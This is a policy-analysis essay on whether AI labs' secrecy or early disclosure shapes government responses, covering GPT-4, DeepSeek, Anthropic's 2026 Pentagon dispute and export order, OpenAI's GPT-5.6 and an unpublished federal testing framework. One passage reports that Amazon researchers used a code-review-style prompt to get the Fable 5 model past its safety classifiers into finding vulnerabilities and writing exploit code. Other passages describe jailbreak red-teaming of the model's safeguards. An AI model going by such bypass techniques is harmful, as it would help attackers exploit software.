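OpenAI withheld more in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives many test results, including a score around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, and discusses risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The report omits the model's size and architecture, the training hardware and computing power, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

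OpenAI kept the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4 secret even in its graphs. To show that it could predict a large model's performance from much smaller ones, it fitted the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training and *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors. It published the resulting curve in units that set GPT-4's computing power at 1, so readers could see that the prediction had worked without learning the actual amount.

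Some outsiders tried to infer the model's size from the curve. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimated about 17 trillion parameters. Outsiders could not check this estimate, which depended on several assumptions, for example that prediction errors on code and on ordinary language were comparable. People who were supposed to prepare defences against misuse of the model were therefore guessing at its basic specifications.

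OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to third parties who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, but it did not promise them to any government. But by June 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, as well as the vice president and members of the cabinet, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). He demonstrated ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, to more than 20 lawmakers over breakfast, and called for regulation in private meetings with leaders of both parties.

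Two months after the GPT-4 report, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. Fung (2023) wrote for CNN that Altman had "charmed the socks off Congress". Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules, although federal agencies had promised to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights laws.

OpenAI courted officials while keeping the details of how GPT-4 worked from the public, so it is a poor test of what happens to a developer who avoids the government altogether. A breakfast demonstration shows lawmakers what a chatbot can do, but not how large the model is or what data it was trained on. The lobbying also gives some support to the capture view, since OpenAI was advising Congress on how to regulate the company when few outsiders could check its technical claims.

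### Promises, an order and its revocation

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of promises to the Biden administration. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists three that concern disclosure:

- to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- to share information about managing risks, including attempts to get around safeguards, with each other, governments, civil society and academics;
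- to report publicly what their systems can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate.

None of these commitments obliged OpenAI to reveal what it had left out of the GPT-4 report. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and leaks, so the government was asking them to keep at least those weights secret. Meta signed the same commitments as OpenAI, even though it had published the weights of its Llama 2 model that same week.

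The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The paper scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, a later signatory, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. The paper also found much of the commitments' wording too vague to show what a company had to do. An administration that does not track which companies have been open can hardly treat the open ones better.

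President Biden's executive order of October 2023 replaced part of this with a duty for developers to report large training runs to the government. This is the period's best sign that secrecy had some effect, since OpenAI had refused seven months earlier to publish how much computing power it had used. But the duty depended on the size of the run, so a developer who published everything would also have had to report. The duty was also mild, since it did not stop anyone from building or selling a model.

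President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The change of president explains the revocation much better than anything the companies had disclosed or hidden, since the labs had not become more candid or less dangerous that month.

Leading labs also agreed to let government institutes in the United States and Britain test their models. Through such agreements, government specialists can learn things about a model that the public does not know. Governments therefore worry less about the labs' secrecy towards the public and have less reason to crack down.

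### The DeepSeek decision

Politics can also protect a company that officials consider dangerous. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI startup, became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable model. A senior State Department official later accused it of supporting China's military and intelligence services and of trying to obtain advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

In 2025, the committee that decides on additions to the Entity List approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. But the Commerce Department did not publish the listings, according to *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies, for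 fear of raising tensions with Beijing. As of June 2026, the department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

The delay came ahead of a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping (Collins, 2026, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*). Stan (2026) concluded in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that "the bureaucracy reached its conclusion and the politics declined to ratify it".

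Using shell companies to buy restricted chips is a way of hiding from the US government, so on the first view we would expect a harsh response. The allegation may well have influenced the committee, although the alleged military work would probably have been enough by itself. The administration then set aside the committee's decision for reasons unrelated to DeepSeek's conduct.

The department did list other companies over suspected concealment that autumn. On 23 November it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Investigators suspected it of getting around export controls to send restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. They had opened the case in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and questioned Megaspeed's chief executive. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked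 Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names seven listed firms, which include six Megaspeed affiliates but not DeepSeek.

The contrast suggests that diplomatic consequences matter, because Beijing would probably object more to the listing of a national champion than of a Singaporean data-centre company. But the seventh firm was a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, so Chinese ownership did not guarantee protection. The evidence against Megaspeed may also have been stronger. And DeepSeek was already notorious, while one of Reuters' sources argued that listings matter most for obscure companies, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do.

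### Why case histories cannot isolate secrecy

Historians can study only the secretive firms that someone has exposed. If 100 firms hid a dangerous product, researchers exposed 20 of them, and governments punished 10 of those 20, governments would appear to have punished half of all secretive firms, when the true share was a tenth. Crypto AG stayed out of the record for decades, so a study of secretive developers written in 1990 would have made co-optation look rarer than it was. OpenAI's count of five groups that had replicated GPT-2 likewise covered only the groups OpenAI knew about.

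Some government measures, such as is-informed letters, are secret too. For months, nobody outside government knew that the committee had approved blacklisting DeepSeek. An AI lab could have received a private warning in 2021 or 2022 that neither side has mentioned. The record's omission of some firms can make governments look harsher than they are, but it also omits some measures, which makes them look milder, and there is no good way to tell which error is larger.

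A third difficulty is confounding, because secrecy tends to accompany dangerous products. Spyware has to be stealthy to work, and OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it thought the model might be dangerous. Secrecy can therefore seem to cause crackdowns even when it doesn't. In an invented example, governments ignore secrecy completely, and crack down on 40 per cent of dangerous products and 5 per cent of harmless ones.

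| | 100 secretive firms | 100 open firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with dangerous products | 80 | 20 |
| Crackdowns on them | 32 | 8 |
| Firms with harmless products | 20 | 80 |
| Crackdowns on them | 1 | 4 |
| All crackdowns | 33 | 12 |

The secretive firms face almost three times as many crackdowns, even though secrecy has no effect. Anyone who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that secrecy raises the risk of a crackdown.

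Governments can also cause developers' secrecy as well as react to it. A developer who expects a crackdown has a reason to hide. In other cases the government asks for secrecy, as when the NSA asked IBM's cipher designers to keep quiet and the White House asked AI labs to keep unreleased model weights secret.

### A comparison that would isolate it

The ideal evidence would be many pairs of developers with equally capable products that had done similar harm. The two developers in each pair would answer to the same government at the same time and have similar political connections, but one would disclose much more. If the secretive developers fared worse, secrecy would be the likely reason.

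It would also help to have a case where something unrelated to danger decided which companies disclosed. A law that requires reports only from companies above a certain size, as some American states now have for AI, could provide such a case, because companies just above the threshold might have products much like those of exempt companies just below it. But there are so few frontier developers that hardly any may be near the threshold. Officials may also give a company less credit for a required report than for a voluntary one.

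The existing record offers only rough pairs.

| Pair | Difference in candour | Reaction | Problem with the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSO and Candiru, 2021 | NSO had spokespeople and a transparency report, while Candiru kept changing its name | The same US blacklisting on the same day | Both had been chosen for punishment, so the pair leaves out firms that escaped |
| Meta and OpenAI, 2023 | Meta published model weights, while OpenAI hid even the size of GPT-4 | The same voluntary commitments | GPT-4 was the more capable model |
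| Megaspeed and DeepSeek, 2025–26 | Little, since officials suspected both of hiding how they or their customers got chips | Blacklisting for Megaspeed, a delay for DeepSeek | The evidence and the alleged offences differed |

Governments treated NSO and Candiru alike, and Meta and OpenAI alike, despite large differences in openness within each pair. They treated Megaspeed and DeepSeek differently, although both faced similar suspicions of concealment. These comparisons fit the view that secrecy matters little, but three flawed pairs cannot rule out a moderate effect.

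### Whether the models were too weak to matter

Critics can object that governments treated the early labs mildly because the models were weak, so the mild treatment is not evidence that governments tolerate secrecy. By OpenAI's own account, GPT-2 usually needed a few attempts to produce a good passage, and only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics. In May 2023 The Spokesman-Review reported Altman's argument that OpenAI was releasing "relatively weak" and "deeply imperfect" technology so that institutions could learn about the risks early. A government that ignores secrecy about an unreliable chatbot may still punish a developer for hiding a cyberweapon.

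This objection is largely right, but it weakens the use of the labs as evidence more than it weakens the view itself. If governments responded mildly because the models were weak, then capability was decisive, as the view holds. But in that case the labs' experience doesn't prove that secrecy is safe for a developer whose product is dangerous. Spyware was doing demonstrable harm in the same years, and the US government blacklisted two of its makers.

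Officials in 2023 did worry about what later AI models might do, however. Senators spent nearly three hours discussing potentially catastrophic harms with Altman, and the White House named biosecurity and cybersecurity among the most significant risks. Officials also knew that OpenAI was withholding technical details, yet they settled for promises and reports. They apparently would not crack down until they could point to harm that had already happened.

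The US government tightened oversight once the models could do more. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing OpenAI's Astra before its release, under a voluntary framework that could give officials access for up to 30 days. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber capability. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic had already gone further than any US government action against an AI lab between 2019 and 2025.

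## Does telling the government first protect a developer? Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic had told US officials a great deal about its most powerful models before the Commerce Department forced two of them off the market in June 2026. It had briefed several agencies on an early version in the spring, and government testers had tried to break the safeguards of the later ones before their launch. If being open with the home government protects developers, it should have protected Anthropic. OpenAI previewed a comparable model to officials in the same weeks and received a request instead of an order. But Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, so the difference may have had little to do with what either company disclosed.

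### The Pentagon dispute

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude model since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans, because it thought Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance.

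Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If he refused, the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

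Congress passed the law behind this designation to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. In a four-page memo, an under secretary argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo also raised the possibility of hidden biases and back doors, but nothing in the government's record showed how Anthropic could have used a back door. The company cannot see the department's prompts or change a model after delivering it. In court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

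A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, and on 27 August ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused privately. The judge rejected this argument because the department had accepted the two limits for two years and its records did not mention a supply chain risk until after the press had reported the dispute. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

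But the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation that the department had made under a different procurement law, Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the ruling, issued on 25 September, the majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and one of the three judges dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.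 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

If the California judge is right, speaking publicly harmed Anthropic more than anything it had withheld from officials. The Pentagon knew about the restrictions and had tolerated them. Years of disclosure to the government did not protect the company once it disagreed openly.

### Mythos Preview and the April briefings

Anthropic had meanwhile built Mythos, a model so good at finding security holes that the company's leaders worried about national security. The public seems to have learned of it in late March, when the press reported on draft announcements that Anthropic had left in an unsecured online store, apparently through a configuration error. On 7 April the company officially announced the model as Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. They were to find and fix flaws in important software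 before similar models became common, in an effort called Project Glasswing.

Before this limited release, Anthropic briefed senior officials on both the offensive and defensive uses of Mythos. *Anthropic, Trump officials meet to discuss Mythos access*, a Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, cites a company official who said the talks included the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Neither that official nor the court record gives a date for the briefings, so some agencies may have first heard of Mythos from the leak. That would make this a weaker example of telling the government first, although the agencies could hardly have learned as much from a leaked draft as from a full briefing.

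Officials took the warning seriously. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and other large banks to the Treasury to make sure they were preparing their defences. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) also quotes Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, as saying that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's candour did not help it in court. A day after the announcement, the appeals court in Washington declined to pause the Pentagon's designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

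Telling the government first may have helped Anthropic more at the White House. On 17 April, seven weeks after the president's ban, Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate from Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Scoop*. One official said that every agency except the Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's products. Another complained that the company was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government".

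The complaint suggests why it is hard to tell whether the briefings helped the developer. Agencies wanted Mythos because it could protect their own networks, and they might have courted its maker just as eagerly if the company had told them nothing in advance.

### The June launch and Amazon's warning

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a stronger model. It gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners without most of the cybersecurity safeguards, and released Fable 5, the same model with the safeguards, to the public. Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

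The government had helped to test this protection. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic disclosed at the launch that the British institute had made progress towards such a method in a brief first test, and added that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible.

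Sources disagree about whether the government agreed to the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who said that the administration had "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models" and failed. Both accounts could be true if different agencies gave different answers. If the official is right, Anthropic told the government first and then launched against the administration's wishes, and its candour would have mattered much less to the officials who had objected.

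The warning that led to the order came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its partners. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Bessent, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A US official said the government then ran its own tests. On 12 June, at the president's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telephoned Amodei to say a letter was coming.

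The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. The company called the flaws found this way minor and said other public models could find them without any special technique. By the end of the month, it had run a fuller comparison in which every model tested could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

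Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing its position. The administration's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. It maintained that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

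The government therefore learned about the bypass from someone other than Anthropic, which had told it about the model. Even a developer that briefs officials thoroughly can look evasive if a partner reports the first serious flaw.

### How the order worked

Lutnick used an is-informed letter. Just Security notes that the department usually sends these letters about particular customers, often Chinese buyers of chips or chip-making equipment. This one required a licence before Anthropic exported or transferred either model to any foreign person in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds:

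- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the department to demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

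Neither ground fits such a broad order well. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for turning a rule about a few countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner. The 2018 act also requires an interagency process with public notice for identifying emerging technologies, and members of Congress later asked whether the department had followed it.

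A more basic objection is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. Its customers send a prompt over the internet and receive an answer, while the model stays on servers that the company controls. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau had none.

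The rule on deemed exports raises the same problem inside the United States because, as an article in Harvard Law Review points out, a Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. Officials might answer that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of its answers. But the article notes that the deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Lutnick's letter, however, was about the models and did not name any such item.

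Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Axios reported that when Amodei realised that evening what compliance would mean, he called Lutnick, who told him that taking the models offline was the goal. The nationality rule thus let the department cut off Americans as well, which export law does not expressly provide for. Transformer concluded that the administration had in effect created a licensing regime for AI models, and the worst version of one, because it acted after the launch and without agreed thresholds.

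### The way back

Anthropic's engineers went to Washington to argue that they had already fixed the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and demanded more changes, according to a US official. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the old safeguards were strong in general but wanted this gap closed.

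On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic's own foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5, the version with safeguards, stayed offline. The department seems to have trusted known users more than safeguards.

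The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as DW reported, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded three commitments, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic gave more detail about what it would provide:

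- early access for government testers to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before publication
- staff and computing power for joint research
- help in writing a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Much of this built on work the company had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic therefore got out of the order through more disclosure of the kind that had failed to prevent it. Whether the bargain counts as co-optation depends on how officials use their early access. The public can read the bargain's outline, as it could with Lotus's 1996 bargain over Notes, but not the protocols.

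Anthropic had sued the Pentagon within days, but it left a customer to challenge the June order in court. Legion LegalTech, a small California company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). When reporters asked Anthropic about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Anthropic had good reason to be polite because it needed an official's signature to reopen its main product, so its thanks are poor evidence that it thought the order lawful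 or fair.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. Later that month, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. On 26 June, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

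*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that by 8 July the White House had cleared a general release for the following day.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with officials before launch | Joint testing of safeguards | Previews for about a month |
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 26 June, to about 20 companies |
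| Government's measure | Binding order three days after launch | Request before launch |
| Stated concern | Foreign military intelligence, and a way past the safeguards | Cybersecurity |
| Period without general access | 12 June to 1 July (19 days) | 26 June to 9 July (13 days) |

The public waited almost as long for GPT-5.6 as it did for the return of Fable 5, but OpenAI suffered much less. It never had to switch off a product that customers were already using, and it faced no threat of prosecution. As Fortune (2026) noted, OpenAI described its restraint as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. It was legally voluntary, but the request came two weeks after OpenAI had watched Anthropic lose its best models in an evening, and few companies would have risked declining. OpenAI also told Axios that such government reviews were not sustainable.

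Both companies told the government before they launched, so early disclosure cannot explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request. The timing of officials' concerns explains more. They could ask OpenAI to wait because it had not yet released anything, but they received the Amazon report when the public already had Fable 5. If Anthropic did refuse an earlier request to pause, the companies also differed in how they responded to the government. In that case, a developer gains little by informing officials unless it is also willing to wait for them.

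### Alarm, retaliation or an invitation

The government says a real security scare led to the order, and the timing is consistent with that. Officials had worried about Mythos since April, the order came soon after Amazon's warning, and the department withdrew it once Anthropic had closed the gap. The NSA, CAISI and the national cyber director all worked on the problem, which makes a grudge against Anthropic a less likely motive. The administration also held back GPT-5.6, even though its maker, OpenAI, was on good terms with the Pentagon.

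Anthropic's test results are the main evidence against this explanation. If every model could write the same exploit code, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have switched to another within minutes. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the Commerce Department's control, could find the same vulnerabilities. But officials can be sincerely alarmed and still be wrong. If the head of Amazon tells them that a dangerous model has a flaw in its safeguards, they may well act before checking how competing models compare.

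Others saw the order as retaliation for the Pentagon dispute. Trump had threatened in February to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help phase out its products, and the California judge later found that the government had punished the company for its speech. The Pentagon again upheld its designation of Anthropic in early June, shortly before the order, as MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported. Just Security observed that nobody had explained why the department had singled out Anthropic's models.

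But the people involved were mostly different. Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, had worked with Wiles to bring Anthropic back into favour. None of the published commitments touched the company's limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, though a government still fighting over those limits might have been expected to demand concessions on them. The department also let the models return within three weeks, while the Pentagon continued its court case. Retaliation alone is therefore a poor explanation for the order. The earlier quarrel may still have made officials quicker to believe the worst about Anthropic, or less willing to settle the matter by telephone.

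A third charge is that Anthropic invited government control by calling its models dangerous. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government eventually believes a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Critics could certainly cite Anthropic's own statements. In its launch post, the company wrote that without safeguards Fable 5's abilities "could be misused to cause serious damage", and that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. It had also long argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, though through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

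The order of events counts against the simple version of this charge. Anthropic gave its starkest warning in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and for two months officials responded mainly by asking for access. They imposed controls only after a specific report of a bypass, when the company was already publicly saying that Fable 5 was safe. However, the earlier warnings probably affected how officials understood that report. If a developer says that only its safeguards prevent serious harm to the public, any hole in them sounds like an emergency. Staying silent might not have helped, because government testers could have discovered the model's abilities themselves and would then have wondered why Anthropic had not mentioned them.

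Alarm best explains why the order came when it did. The Pentagon dispute and Anthropic's own warnings more plausibly explain its severity. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, could not decide at the time whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The public evidence does not rule out a mixture.

### What evidence would decide

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June and asked for answers by 26 June. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is a good guide to what outsiders would need to know, and several questions bear directly on the rival explanations.

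| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The government's technical tests of Fable 5, with their dates | Tests finished before the order, showing abilities that other models lacked, would support real alarm |
| Results for other companies' models on the same tests | Equal results that officials knew about and ignored would point towards retaliation |
| The first message of concern to Anthropic, and any request to pause | A clear request that the company refused would make the order look like a last resort |
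| Similar letters to other developers | A letter to a friendly company over a similar flaw would weaken the case for retaliation |

Internal messages between the Commerce Department, the White House and the Pentagon would be even more useful. The California judge could identify retaliation in the earlier dispute because officials had expressed their anger in social media posts and in the memo itself. No comparable documents about the June order are public. When Lutnick withdrew the order, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), but that word is consistent with any of the three accounts.

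Girnus has a point that Anthropic invited control if the officials who drafted the order relied on the company's press releases to establish the danger. If they relied instead on Amazon's report and the NSA's tests, they might have issued the same order against a developer that had never warned anyone. The government's response the next time a company reports a weakness in a competitor's safeguards will also help test the charge, particularly if that competitor has boasted less about the dangers of its model and has no dispute with the Pentagon.

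## Does private disclosure shut out the public? The unpublished US framework and the encryption findings

To get its models back online in June, Anthropic promised officials early access, prompt warnings about jailbreaks and help with a security standard. The US government has since written terms of early access for other leading developers and declined to publish them. In December, two AI companies confirmed they had privately told officials about weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Telling officials in private can keep dangerous details from criminals and foreign spies. It also lets officials and companies decide between themselves what everyone else may know, and people outside the arrangement cannot judge whether it serves them.

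### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

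Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other agencies and White House advisers. Developers can join a voluntary framework that lets them ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it early.

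In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait through a second period of restricted access, which the order does not limit.

Section 3 ends with a statement that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Under a standard clause at the end of the order, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer therefore could not rely on the order in court if officials kept its model for 40 days.

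The NSA's role is contentious because the agency both breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones, and a model that finds security holes is useful for both. The order mentions requirements on how officials may use a developer's model but leaves the details to the unpublished framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use a model to collect flaws for spying before the trusted partners have a chance to fix them. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian body in charge, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

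### Seven unpublished pages

The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026). Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 3 August that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. The official added that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three, but that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone.

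The next day officials went through the document with invited companies. Some of those briefed told Axios that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and employees, apparently including the developer's, have limited access. The Daily Signal reported that officials also told the companies that they were considering adding open-weight models.

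Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains the group's reasons. A first batch of 132 pages arrived within two weeks, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) qualifies its own title with "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on the main points. It did so despite a September agreement with the group, which is mentioned in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the government's index of the records.

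| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal advice |
| A draft of the executive order from 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Protection for internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before release, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same law, and confidential business information |

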